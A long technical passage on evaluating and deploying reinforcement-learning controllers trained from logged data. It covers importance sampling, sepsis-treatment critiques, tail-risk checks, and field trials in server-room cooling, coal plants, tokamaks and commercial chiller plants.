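*Doubly robust* estimators start from a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over the log of

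Q̂(s, π) + w · (r − Q̂(s, a)),

where Q̂(s, π) is the predicted value of the new policy's choice. Suppose the model predicts −5 for slow fans, the true value is −7, and the baseline chooses slow fans once in 20 visits. On that visit the weight is 20 and the correction is 20 × (−7 + 5) = −40. On the other 19 visits it is zero. The average correction is −2, which gives the right answer of −7.

The estimate is right on average if either the model or the baseline's probabilities are correct, but with few visits it varies widely depending on whether the log includes a −40. If the baseline never slows the fans, the correction is always zero and the estimate stays at −5. Wang describes these corrections as hedges. They offset some of the noise but add no information about actions missing from the log.

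### A test on building-control data

Most building controllers follow deterministic rules, so neither importance sampling nor doubly robust correction can be used. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020) therefore tested a model-based estimate in *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning*. Their "historical" data came from a simulation of a 600-square-metre space at Carnegie Mellon University. A proportional controller, calibrated to the real system, set the temperature of the heating water from January to March. Because the building was simulated, they could run each new policy and compare the result with the estimate.

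The researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the next temperature from the last twelve readings, the water temperature and outside disturbances. On a different year's weather, its typical error was 0.14 °C. When they used it to evaluate ten policies, the average error was 1.84% for energy use and 14.1% for discomfort, measured as the squared distance from the setpoint. The model consistently overestimated both but hardly changed the order of the policies, so an engineer using it would still have picked the best one.

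The uncertainty estimates were less reliable. Chen and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data to get 95% intervals. For the policy they examined most closely, the true energy cost fell inside the interval and the true comfort cost fell outside it. As they explain, resampling cannot account for an unsuitable type of model or for conditions that the data never included. (Google's engineers wrote unit tests for their cooling model, which a later section describes.)

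All ten policies were imitations of the baseline, saved at different stages of training, so they mostly repeated actions already in the data. That is close to the easiest case for this method. A controller designed to save energy would depart further from the logged actions. The error was also larger for comfort, the quantity more closely related to a temperature limit.

### What hospital records showed about sepsis treatment

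In medicine, researchers usually cannot run a new policy to check the estimate. For *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski and colleagues used records from 17,083 intensive-care admissions to learn when to give sepsis patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. They evaluated the policy on records from 79,073 admissions at other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling estimated a median value of 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors', on a scale from −100 (death) to 100 (survival). Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's.

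Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors in the original AI Clinician paper. When they reproduced the method on 5,366 patients, the best learned policy again scored higher than the doctors, yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

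Importance weights can make a new policy look better than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill, get no drugs and survive. The other 20 are severely ill, all get drugs, and 10 die. Under the doctors' treatment, 90% of patients survive. A policy that never gives drugs matches the doctors' decisions only in the 80 mild cases, so weighted importance sampling gives the severe cases zero weight and estimates that everyone would survive. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* warns of the same problem with policies that withhold treatment from critical patients. In a server room, hot afternoons could get zero weight in the same way, leaving an estimate based on cool days.

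The original team replied that it aimed to demonstrate a principle, not to publish a device ready for clinical use. Three of its members also helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which includes hidden confounding among its warnings about such studies. Severely ill patients may get fluids earlier and still die more often, so early fluids look harmful unless the records show how ill the patients were. Such confounding also weakens the finding about matching doses, since doctors and the policy may agree most often on the easier cases.

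Gottesman and colleagues also report that, for one sepsis policy, the effective sample was only a few dozen of 3,855 patients. They suggest that such data are most reliable for refining current practice, where the new policy stays close to the old one. A later paper on a sedative used in intensive care, *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, had the same problem. Its effective samples were 3 of 2,531 patients and 8 of 274, which the researchers concluded were too small to evaluate their policy with reasonable certainty.

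Researchers can use simulated patients to measure the error in an estimate made from old data. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a sepsis simulator in which the learner had no access to the patients' glucose level or whether they had diabetes. Weighted importance sampling and a model-based estimate both greatly overestimated the learned policy's reward, so agreement between two estimators is weak evidence of accuracy when both lack the same information.

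More records of the same kind do not help. In another simulation with hidden diabetes, *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) found that extra data did not reduce the uncertainty due to confounding. This uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on the hidden condition. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) instead calculates how much worse than standard care a new policy could be in the worst case. A policy passes if it improves on standard care even then, but the calculation requires an assumed limit on how strong the hidden influence is.

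### The right order and the wrong level

An owner choosing among controllers by electricity use only needs estimates that rank them correctly, but checking a safety limit requires the estimated values themselves to be accurate. Suppose three policies would overheat a rack for 10, 20 and 30 minutes a month, and the estimates are 5, 10 and 15. The ranking is correct, but with a limit of 12 minutes the owner would approve the second policy, which actually overheats the rack for 20 minutes.

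*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that cost values learned from logs tend to be too low. Its method trains several cost estimators and compares an upper estimate with the cost limit, which leaves fewer policies to choose from. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fitted Q evaluation instead overestimated costs, often placing actions that were probably acceptable over the limit, and the controller earned little reward. Using fitted Q evaluation for rewards worked about as well as the paper's original method, because there it only had to rank actions.

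A policy can meet a cost budget on average and still exceed it badly in a few episodes, so even an accurate estimate of the average can hide serious risk. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, propose also checking the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes. They ran policies from five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode, and the average over the worst 10% was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm had a mean cost of 19 across all episodes and 139 across the worst 10%.

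To estimate such quantities from logs, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) first estimates the whole distribution of outcomes, then calculates the chosen risk measure from it. The method covers single decisions, not long sequences. Estimates of the tail also depend on very little data. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, an average over the worst share ε of N episodes uses only about εN of them, so for the worst 1% of 500 days it uses five days.

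A guarantee about the training data does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) label 200 logged trajectories as over or under budget and use them to select a training set. If the selection passes a test, the test certifies that at most 25% of the selected trajectories are unsafe, and the chance of issuing a wrong certificate is at most 10%. They then train a policy to imitate the selected trajectories. On one task, where the selection failed the test in most trials, three of five training runs produced policies with average costs between 4.7 and 7.3. The other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1, over the budget of 25.

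Nothing measured before deployment would have identified the two bad policies. Properties of the selected data, such as its size and its share of unsafe trajectories, each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost. Haroon and Fleming had to run the policies to identify the bad ones, and needed 2,000 episodes per policy to certify the average cost on 10 of 15 tasks.

### Why rare failures are the hardest to estimate

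If a new controller has a chance p of a breach each day, and days are independent, the probability of n days without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such days, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is about 3/n. After 100 days without a breach, the chance could still be 3% a day, or about 11 breaches a year. Showing that breaches happen less than once in ten years would take about 30 years without one. Real days are also not independent, so a hundred mild days in a row provide little evidence about how the controller would perform in a heatwave.

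Those figures assume that the new controller is already running. With a log from the baseline controller, the bound depends on the effective sample size instead. If that is 36 days, and each day counts as an independent trial, a log with no failures gives an upper bound of about 8% on the daily failure rate. With an effective sample of three, as in the sedative study, the exact bound is 63%.

Importance sampling makes rare events even rarer in the data that counts toward the estimate. Suppose the new policy causes a breach in one run in 1,000, and one logged run in 1,024 matches it. Only about one logged run in a million then both matches the policy and contains a breach. Until such a run appears, the estimated risk is zero. If one appears among 100,000 runs, its weight of 1,024 raises the estimate to about 1%, ten times the true risk.

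*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same scarcity by directing a limited number of tests to the states and actions that most affect the worst outcomes. This requires a simulator, or a plant that engineers can bring into chosen conditions. A learned model can predict a breach that no log contains, but if the old controller never varied its response, that prediction depends on an effect of the fan that engineers cannot estimate from the log.

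## Field trials of controllers trained only on logs

Only a live trial can measure how a new controller performs in conditions missing from its log. The strongest positive evidence comes from a commercial data centre in China, where a team led by Tsinghua University used a policy trained only on logs to control the cooling of two server rooms during 2024. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,000 hours of operation, a 14% to 21% improvement in cooling efficiency and no breach of the temperature limit.

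### Two server rooms under PID control

The rooms hold servers for a large video-sharing website. Cold water from a central plant flows through cooling units at the sides of each room, and fans blow the cooled air towards the racks. Each unit has two settings, the fan speed and the opening of its water valve. Room A has 11 units and Room B has 10. The temperature limit in the cold aisles is 25 °C, which is usual in the industry.

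The baseline was a set of PID controllers. The team trained on about 20 months of logs from Room A and 15 months from Room B (roughly 180,000 and 140,000 records at five-minute intervals). Zhan and colleagues explain that operators seldom changed the temperature setpoints, so the fan speeds and valve openings stayed within a small range, and most other readings clustered around a single value. The logs therefore contain few of the changes needed to learn how strongly the fans act.

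The state has about 80 numbers, including temperatures and humidity in the aisles, temperatures at the racks, and the temperatures of the air and water passing through each unit. The controller cannot influence two of the inputs, the temperature of the incoming water and the power the servers use. For the room with 11 units, the action has 22 numbers, a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit.

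The reward at each step is

r = r₀ − β₁·Σ f³ − β₂·Σ ln(1 + e^(T − ρ_T)) − β₃·Σ o − β₄·Σ ln(1 + e^(L − ρ_L)),

where f and o are the fan speed and valve opening of each unit, T is the reading of each cold-aisle sensor, L is the temperature of the air leaving each unit, and ρ_T and ρ_L are the limits on those temperatures. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the cube of f stands for fan power. The temperature penalty starts before the limit: for each sensor it is 0.13 at two degrees below, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above.

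Each weight β is one divided by the average size of its term in the log, so that all four terms matter about equally. This saves tuning, but it makes the strength of the penalty depend on the old controller. If the baseline kept all 20 sensors in a room three degrees below the limit, letting one sensor rise to one degree above the limit would lower the reward by 1.3 points, while slowing every fan by 20% would raise it by only 0.49. If the baseline kept the sensors half a degree below the limit instead, the same breach would lower the reward by only 0.09 points, and the policy would increase its reward by overheating that aisle. Satija and colleagues described this weakness of penalties in the reward. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may not ensure safety under some conditions, and they propose treating the constraint separately in future work.

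### How the policy learns from narrow data

The method has six steps:

1. Represent the room as a graph, with a node for each sensor and each cooling unit. Links join sensors that are close together and join each unit to the sensors it affects.
2. Train a neural network on this graph to compress the state and action into shorter descriptions, z_s and z_a, from which a decoder can recover the originals.
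3. Train a forward model f, which predicts how z_s will change over one step, and a reverse model g, which starts from the next state and predicts the same change with the opposite sign.
4. Penalise disagreement between the two models. If Δ is the change that f predicts, the penalty is ‖Δ + g(z_s + Δ, z_a)‖², which is zero when g exactly reverses that change.
5. Learn action values Q from the logged transitions, using the compressed descriptions as input.
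6. Train the policy π to maximise λ·Q − (π(s) − a)² − (the disagreement from step 4), where a is the logged action and both Q and the disagreement refer to the policy's own action.

Step 6 adds the disagreement term to the TD3+BC objective. Here the dynamics model supplies the inputs to Q rather than simulating future steps, and its disagreement term discourages actions that do not fit the patterns it has learned.

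The weight λ equals a constant α divided by the average size of Q. The team tried values of α from 2.5 to 10 and found that raising it within reason saved more energy. Suppose the policy moves all 22 settings, which run from 0 to 1, by 0.1 from their logged values. If the closeness term sums the squared differences across the settings, the penalty is 0.22. The move then improves the training objective only if it raises Q by more than about 9% of its average size when α = 2.5, or about 2% when α = 10.

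Zhan and colleagues justify step 4 by *time-reversal symmetry*, the principle that the underlying laws of physics keep the same form when time runs backwards. The penalty uses a weaker condition, requiring only that the forward and reverse models agree. In the linear server room, the forward model is f(x, u) = (a − 1)·x + b·u, and every plant with nonzero a has a reverse model that agrees with it perfectly. All three plants in the earlier table therefore satisfy the condition, including the one whose fans have no effect. The penalty can discourage erratic predictions, but it can't be used to learn the fans' effect if the log doesn't show it.

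Some information about the fans' effect may have come from the PID controllers' use of past errors. The graph also helps the network by specifying which units can affect which sensors, though not how strongly.

### Handing over the cooling units in stages

Before going live, the team ran offline evaluation tests and inspected the policies' proposed actions without applying them. The chosen policy then sent commands to the units every five minutes. The software smoothed these commands by averaging each output with the previous four. A single odd output could therefore contribute only a fifth of a command, but the averaging added a mean delay of ten minutes.

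At first, the data centre's operator allowed the team to control only four units in each room, placed in pairs on opposite sides of the same aisles. PID controllers kept running the rest. After those tests went well, the team expanded its control to six units and finally to all of them.

The linear example shows what staged handovers can and cannot establish. Suppose 11 equal units cool one well-mixed room, and each handover switches some of them from the baseline, u = −1.2x, to the gentler controller, u = −0.2x. If p is the share handed over, each step multiplies a temperature deviation by 0.6 + b·p.

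| Units handed over | First plant (b = 0.5) | Second plant (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 11 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 of 11 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 6 of 11 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 11 of 11 | 1.10 (diverges) | 0.85 |

In the first plant, the gentler controller passes two stages because the remaining PID units correct its mistakes, then fails at the third. Counting breaches would give no warning, but an engineer who measured how quickly deviations fade at each stage would see 0.60, 0.78 and 0.87, and could predict the failure from the trend. The first handover would also let the engineer tell apart the two plants, whose logs under the baseline were identical. Besides being a precaution, a staged handover is an experiment that creates some of the variation missing from the log.

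### Energy use and temperature

The team measured efficiency as the cooling units' electricity use divided by the servers', so a lower ratio is better. The comparison used periods with similar server loads.

| Units under the learned policy | Room A: units' power | Room A: ratio | Room B: units' power | Room B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PID), 5–6 May | 23.8–24.5 kW | 4.32–4.42% | 36.4–37.2 kW | 6.03–6.04% |
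| Four, 7–9 May | 19.9–20.2 kW | 3.62–3.68% | 30.6–31.8 kW | 5.16–5.19% |
| Six, 23–29 September | 20.8 kW | 3.63% | 29.2 kW | 5.06% |
| All, October and November | 19.7 kW | 3.40% | 30.1 kW | 4.85% |

The ratio fell by 14–18% with four units and by 20–21% with all of them. Controlling all the units saved about 4 kW in Room A and 6 kW in Room B, or roughly 1% of what the servers used. The percentages do not include the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water.

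The saving came mostly from running the fans more slowly while opening the water valves slightly wider, as measured in a two-day comparison in Room B. Under PID control, several fans had stayed at almost the same speed for long periods, while the policy kept adjusting them. The cold aisles were slightly cooler under the policy than under PID control, so the saving did not require a warmer room. For the same reason, the trial provides little evidence about how the policy would behave close to 25 °C.

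Opening the valves wider could have shifted energy use from the fans to the water plant. To check this, the team compared the days before and after each full handover, 10–11 November in Room A and 29–30 October in Room B. The chilled-water pump frequency and incoming water temperature stayed about the same. This suggests that the plant's energy use did not rise, but the evidence is indirect because neither figure measures the plant's electricity use. The physics also supports this conclusion, since the plant has to remove the servers' heat in either case, and slower fans add less heat of their own.

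### How strong is the comparison?

The researchers chose periods with similar loads afterwards instead of assigning the controllers to days at random. They calculated the reductions for September to November against PID results from May, so differences in weather, water temperature or how jobs were placed among the servers could account for part of those reductions.

They are unlikely to account for most of it. The first policy runs took place within three days of the PID runs, at the same hours. The PID ratio differed between its two days by about 2% in Room A and hardly at all in Room B, much less than the drop of 14% or more. The ratio also fell in the autumn before-and-after checks once the policy took over all the units, so the evidence for full control does not come only from May.

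The longest comparison used four units in Room B. The policy ran from 17 June to 1 July and the PID controllers from 2 to 16 July. Zhan and colleagues plotted each hour's ratio against server load and found that the policy's ratio was lower across the whole range, with the largest savings at high loads. Both controllers kept the cold aisles below 25 °C. Hot-aisle temperatures clustered around 29 °C and 31.5 °C under PID control but stayed near 30 °C under the policy, which suggests that the policy cooled more evenly. Each controller ran for only one 14-day block, so a change in conditions between June and July would affect every hour of one controller's data. Choosing the controller at random each day would have given a more reliable estimate with little extra effort.

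A shorter test did compare the controllers at the same time. When the load on one rack dropped sharply and rose again, the PID controller on one unit did not change its fan speed and barely moved its valve, while the policy promptly adjusted another unit. In three-hour sessions, the team also varied how many units the policy controlled, from one to all of them. Efficiency generally improved as the number grew.

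The safety record is harder to interpret. If breaches happen independently and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one give a 95% upper bound of about 13 breaches a year. This bound also assumes that all the hours tested the same controller, although they cover two rooms and different numbers of units. The full-control runs in the table lasted 24 hours in Room A and about 55 in Room B. Those 79 hours alone are compatible with nearly one breach a day. The measured temperatures are better evidence than the breach count because the cold aisles stayed well below the limit. But that margin is mainly evidence about ordinary operation, and much weaker evidence about a failed pump or an exceptional heatwave.

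Global Data Solutions, a company that helped fund the work and supported the experiments, employed four of the 13 authors. The Tsinghua group's project page advertises jobs at a start-up it is building to sell industrial control of this kind. These commercial interests deserve some weight. They don't make the measurements wrong, but a trial by an independent team at another site would add more evidence than further hours at this one. Zhan and colleagues list the use of a single commercial site as a limitation.

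### The 22-server testbed

The team could not test riskier methods in a working data centre, so it built a small one with 22 servers and a single cooling unit. The controller chose only one setting, the target temperature of the air entering the unit, and updated it every two minutes. The training log held about 43,000 records from 61 days. It had much better coverage than the logs from the commercial rooms because the team had deliberately varied the server loads and control settings.

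Each method ran for six hours at each of three loads between 4.9 and 8.0 kW, with a temperature limit of 22 °C. Two methods, CQL and CCA, used less energy but exceeded the limit. CCA is a data-centre cooling method that normally learns by trial and error in a simulator, but the researchers trained it on the log. Their own policy never exceeded the limit and was more efficient than the PID controller, implicit Q-learning (an offline method), a predictive controller based on Google's design, and FISOR, which learns the states from which a violation can still be avoided.

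CQL's failure matters because the algorithm is pessimistic about actions for which the log has little data, whatever temperatures they produce. An action can be common in the log and save energy, yet still lead to temperatures above a limit that the old controller did not have to meet. CQL did best on the original NeoRL tasks but worse than the baseline on insulin dosing, so its results elsewhere would have been a poor guide to its performance here.

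The team also removed parts of its method to see what they contributed. On Room B's logs, the graph structure reduced the error of multi-step predictions, especially over longer horizons, and the time-reversal term also reduced it. These tests used data from the PID controllers, so they did not measure how accurately the model predicts the effect of other actions. In a more relevant live test on the testbed, policies trained with the time-reversal term were much more efficient at both low and high loads than policies trained without it.

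In another test, the researchers multiplied the weight of the cold-aisle penalty by 5 and by 10. No version broke the limit. As the weight increased, the energy ratio went from 29.7% to 29.4% to 31.0% at low load, and from 26.9% to 27.5% to 26.1% at high load. They conclude that the method does not need careful tuning of this weight. Because the ratio did not consistently rise or fall, the results also suggest that separate six-hour runs can differ by about a percentage point for other reasons, so small gaps between methods on the testbed may not reflect real differences.

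### Advice to operators in coal-fired power stations

An earlier project by some of the same researchers left the final decision on settings to human operators. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends settings for burning coal more efficiently. Four large power stations in China adopted it. Its screen shows the current value of each setting next to the recommended one and marks large differences in colour.

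The logs covered one to two years of each plant's operation, mostly under semi-automatic control with operators making many of the choices. The team left out older records because the equipment had since changed and worn. They derived 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions from more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. The resulting dataset had one to two million records, taken every 20 to 30 seconds. Human decisions probably made these logs more varied than those of the server rooms, but they also raise the risk of confounding.

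DeepThermal first learns a simulator of the plant. The network has three linked parts, for grinding the coal, burning it and producing steam, so that its structure follows the physical process. The policy trains on real records and simulated ones, with two filters on the simulated data:

1. The software adds small random changes to the inputs of each prediction. If the output varies too much, it discards that simulated step as unreliable.
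2. It estimates how common similar states and actions are in the log. If they are rarer than a set threshold, it divides the reward by 1 + κ·(threshold − estimate). With κ = 5 and a shortfall of 0.2, the reward is halved.

A separate critic estimates the penalty for breaking limits on load, internal pressure and temperature, and a Lagrange multiplier weights this penalty against the reward during training.

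The first filter would miss a model that wrongly ignores an action. Such a model gives the same prediction however much that action changes, so the filter treats it as reliable. The plant model in which the fans had no effect would pass easily. The second filter offers some protection, but only if the ignored actions are rare in the log.

The reported trials were before-and-after tests, most lasting between one and one and a half hours. At the Nanning station, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at three different loads. At Langfang, three tests in July 2020 gave maximum gains of 0.56, 0.65 and 0.51 points. The team estimates that a half-point gain saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

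But each reported gain is the highest efficiency during the test minus the efficiency at the start, which exaggerates the improvement. If efficiency fluctuated around a constant level with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.46 points above the average. Other measurements make a real improvement more likely. In the 200-megawatt test at Langfang, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 °C to 128.1 °C, and nitrogen oxide emissions fell from about 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre. In the 300-megawatt test, the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%.

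The researchers report that all four stations operated safely and that the system passed acceptance checks by industry experts. Operators could ignore bad recommendations, so these results reflect both the policy and the operators' judgment. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the recommendations and how much from operators paying closer attention during the test. The team designed the system to be retrained every few months on new records so that it could adjust to equipment wear. An owner who wants to start cautiously could also have a policy make recommendations for operators to carry out, provided that the plant changes slowly enough for a person to act on each one.

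### Plasma control from past experiments

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Each run, called a shot, lasts only a few seconds, so a person cannot approve each action. In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) trained a controller on 15,534 shots recorded over 18 years on the DIII-D device in San Diego.

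These data come from many experiments with different aims, so the learner benefits from a wider range of actions than a plant's log contains. But the data lack a single baseline to improve on, and few of the shots were aimed at the goal set for the new controller.

The team trained an ensemble of dynamics models, then trained a policy in them with PPO. They did not penalize uncertainty, because tuning the penalty's weight would have required tests on the real device. Instead, they varied the model during training so that the policy had to work under many possible dynamics. They chose among the finished policies using a second set of models whose training data also included shots withheld from the first set.

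On the most recent tenth of the shots, the models explained only 46% of the variance in the main pressure measure and an average of 33% across all outputs. They also underestimated their own errors.

In the live trial, the policy could change only the power and torque from eight beams of injected particles. Most other settings came from an earlier reference shot. The researchers also tested one target at a time, with the policy using power to control the plasma's pressure and torque to control its rotation.

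The pressure followed its rising targets at first, then overshot the last one and began to oscillate. The plasma then suffered a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement, and the controller could no longer control it. The team later found a bug that made the beams change by more than the policy requested when they were already heavily used. When the researchers replayed the shot in their models, the pressure in many replays could not reach the highest target, and the policy kept adding power. Its reward measured only the distance to the targets, so it did not penalize the extra power. The rotation test had no such failure, but the controller tracked its targets poorly. Char and colleagues had no time to run the existing pressure controllers for comparison, but expected them to be more reliable.

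The models gave better results when they were used only to plan. A search over constant settings, run in advance, yielded 3.6 megawatts of power and 2.1 newton-metres of torque. With these settings, the pressure came very close to its target, but the rotation fell short. This suggests that the models contained useful information and that feedback control demanded more of them.

Two follow-ups appeared in 2026. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues used about 18,000 shots to control how fast the plasma rotates at every distance from its centre. They first compared 13 methods inside their learned models. PPO had the lowest error, 29.5, while imitation scored 36.5, CQL 80.8 and MOPO 84.6. They attribute the poor results of several methods to excessive caution on a small dataset. The comparison probably favours PPO because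 the test used the same ensemble PPO had trained in.

Sonker and colleagues report one shot on the real device. When the target changed, the policy adjusted the beams and the gas supply in sensible directions, but the rotation stayed off target by a steady amount. They attribute this error to training the models on profiles that software reconstructs and smooths after each shot, whereas the live policy received noisier real-time estimates. The owner of a server room could make the same mistake by training a policy on cleaned hourly averages and then connecting it to raw sensors.

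The second follow-up, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026), addressed this mismatch by training a converter on about 5,000 shots to turn the smooth reconstructions into realistic live readings, then training the policy on those readings. The team also gave the policy a memory, taken from the dynamics model, that helps it distinguish plasmas that look alike at one moment but develop differently. In tests on imitation live readings, where a perfect score is zero, the converter improved the rotation score from −1,032 to −405 and the temperature score from −353 to −247.

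The live results were mixed:

| Quantity controlled | Average target | Typical error | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 139 km/s | 27 km/s | 10 km/s too high |
| Electron temperature | 1.40 keV | 0.72 keV | 0.56 keV too high |

Each row reports a single shot. In the rotation test, a false spike in the readings, which the researchers attribute mostly to diagnostic errors, led the policy to cut the beam power and overshoot. In the other test, the temperature was already rising sharply when the policy took over. Sonker and colleagues describe both shots as demonstrations and note that their training did not include sensor or actuator failures, which are common on the real device.

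Time on the tokamak is scarce, so most comparisons still take place in learned models. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) builds its test environment from DIII-D records and compares methods on four control tasks. Model-based methods had the best average results on most of them, but no method was best on all four. These rankings are limited by what the learned models leave out. The 2023 disruption, for example, followed a beam fault that the training models did not include.

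## Field trials where the logs were not enough

The Tsinghua team got useful policies from narrow logs, but other teams could not tell from their logs what the controls did, so they had to collect new data from the running plant. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented case, a trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. Their system, BCOOLER, controlled the cooling at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

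### A model that ignored its actions

Each site has a chiller plant, which cools water for the air conditioning. The chillers move heat from this water into a second loop, the condenser water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Every five minutes, BCOOLER could choose 12 settings, such as the number of pumps to run and the temperature of the water leaving each chiller. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

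The baseline controller followed fixed rules written by engineers, and the team had less than a year of its logs. Because the rules were deterministic and many settings stayed the same throughout, the logs contained little excitation, which is the variation in control inputs needed to learn how a system responds.

A neural network trained on these logs had a low prediction error. But when the engineers changed the actions in its input and kept the state fixed, its predictions often stayed the same. The network was predicting from the state alone, which adds almost no error when the actions in the logs hardly change. Such a network is useless for control because it predicts the same energy use for every setting. The third plant in the server-room table, whose fans had no effect, was an invented example of this mistake.

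### Unit tests for a model

Because prediction error did not reveal the fault, the team wrote "model unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on software. Each test takes a recorded state, changes one action, and compares the resulting change in the model's prediction with what engineers expect. For example, in the records, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of heat) but less at 800 tons, so a model that predicts no difference at 200 tons fails the test.

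The engineers compiled a few dozen of these relationships from expert knowledge and the plant's records. They scaled the gaps between predicted and expected changes to make different quantities comparable, then averaged the scaled gaps. This average became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

To improve the score, the team kept 50 of the 176 available state measurements and split the network into parts, each with only the inputs relevant to its own predictions. This sometimes raised ordinary prediction error, but the team accepted that in return for a model that responded properly to actions.

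Unit tests can only check what engineers already know. In the linear server room, a test based on the known range for b (0.2 to 0.5) would reject the model whose fans have no effect and the 100 models that all predicted slower fans would cool the room. It would accept both b = 0.25 and b = 0.5, so it could not show whether the gentler controller is safe.

### Why the team discarded most of its data

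Even with the new design, the network did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team solved this by training only on data recorded while BCOOLER was in control, ignoring the baseline's logs, which were about ten times larger. Luo and colleagues suggest that the baseline's fixed rules had created correlations too strong for the model to disentangle.

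Extra baseline records would not harm the linear model in the example, but they are more likely to harm a neural network trained to minimise average error. If the number of pumps is nearly constant in ten of every eleven records, the network can predict well on most of the data without using that number. The older records may also describe equipment that has since changed. The team had no time to compare models live, so its explanation remains a hypothesis.

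Collecting the replacement data was slow. A plant that records every five minutes produces about 300 samples a day, but the site managers expected the new controller to match the baseline within a few weeks.

### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

BCOOLER trains ten networks that differ in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the data. Each network predicts the average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained readings will reach. The networks learn these values directly from recorded outcomes, which avoids the runaway estimates of Q-learning. At each step, the controller does the following:

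1. It generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the fixed rules on actions.
2. It predicts the power use and the constrained readings for each combination.
3. It discards a combination if any reading would break its limit under a pessimistic prediction, which is one standard deviation worse than the average of the ten networks.
4. In 95% of steps, it applies the remaining combination with the lowest value of predicted power plus one standard deviation.
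5. In the other 5%, it picks a combination at random, favouring those with a low value of predicted power minus one standard deviation.

Suppose a water temperature must stay below 45 °F, and the networks predict 44.6 °F for one combination, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F. The pessimistic prediction is 45.1 °F, so the controller discards that combination. Now suppose two others pass, the first with a predicted power of 500 kW and a standard deviation of 10 kW, the second with 510 kW and 40 kW. Under the normal rule, the controller adds the standard deviation to each prediction, getting 510 and 550 kW, and picks the first, more certain combination. Under the exploratory rule, it subtracts the standard deviation, getting 490 and 470 kW, and favours the second, less certain one.

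Exploration uses the same filtered list as normal operation, so it never tries a combination that the model predicts to be unsafe. It accounts for about 14 steps in a full day of control. The networks are also retrained every day on the latest data, which can change the settings they select and add further variation.

A 15-minute prediction is too short for deciding how many chillers to run, because each chiller may switch on or off only once every two hours. The engineers used expert knowledge and past data to write a separate rule for that decision.

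### Alternating days

To measure the savings, the team let BCOOLER and the baseline control the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. Both controllers therefore faced similar weather and, because a week has an odd number of days, each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's choices could still affect the results. The team grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the controllers within each group. They then averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

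BCOOLER saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 9% to the campus. The trial design makes these figures more convincing than figures from comparing separate fortnights or seasons. In one of the trials, BCOOLER kept the constrained readings within their limits about as often as the baseline did. Both controllers sometimes let readings go outside the limits, partly because some limits were too tight at first.

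Engineers had tuned the baseline before the trial, so savings at an untuned plant might be larger. However, the time of year could have raised the measured savings, because BCOOLER saved most at low loads and in cool weather, when the equipment was further from its maximum capacity. The results by weather and load for one site cover only 19 July to 1 November. Savings grew during the trial, but the team could not tell whether this came from better data, software fixes or autumn weather.

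In *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) had announced a much larger saving in Google's own data centres. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such figures are not always directly comparable and may be little help in predicting what another operator would save.

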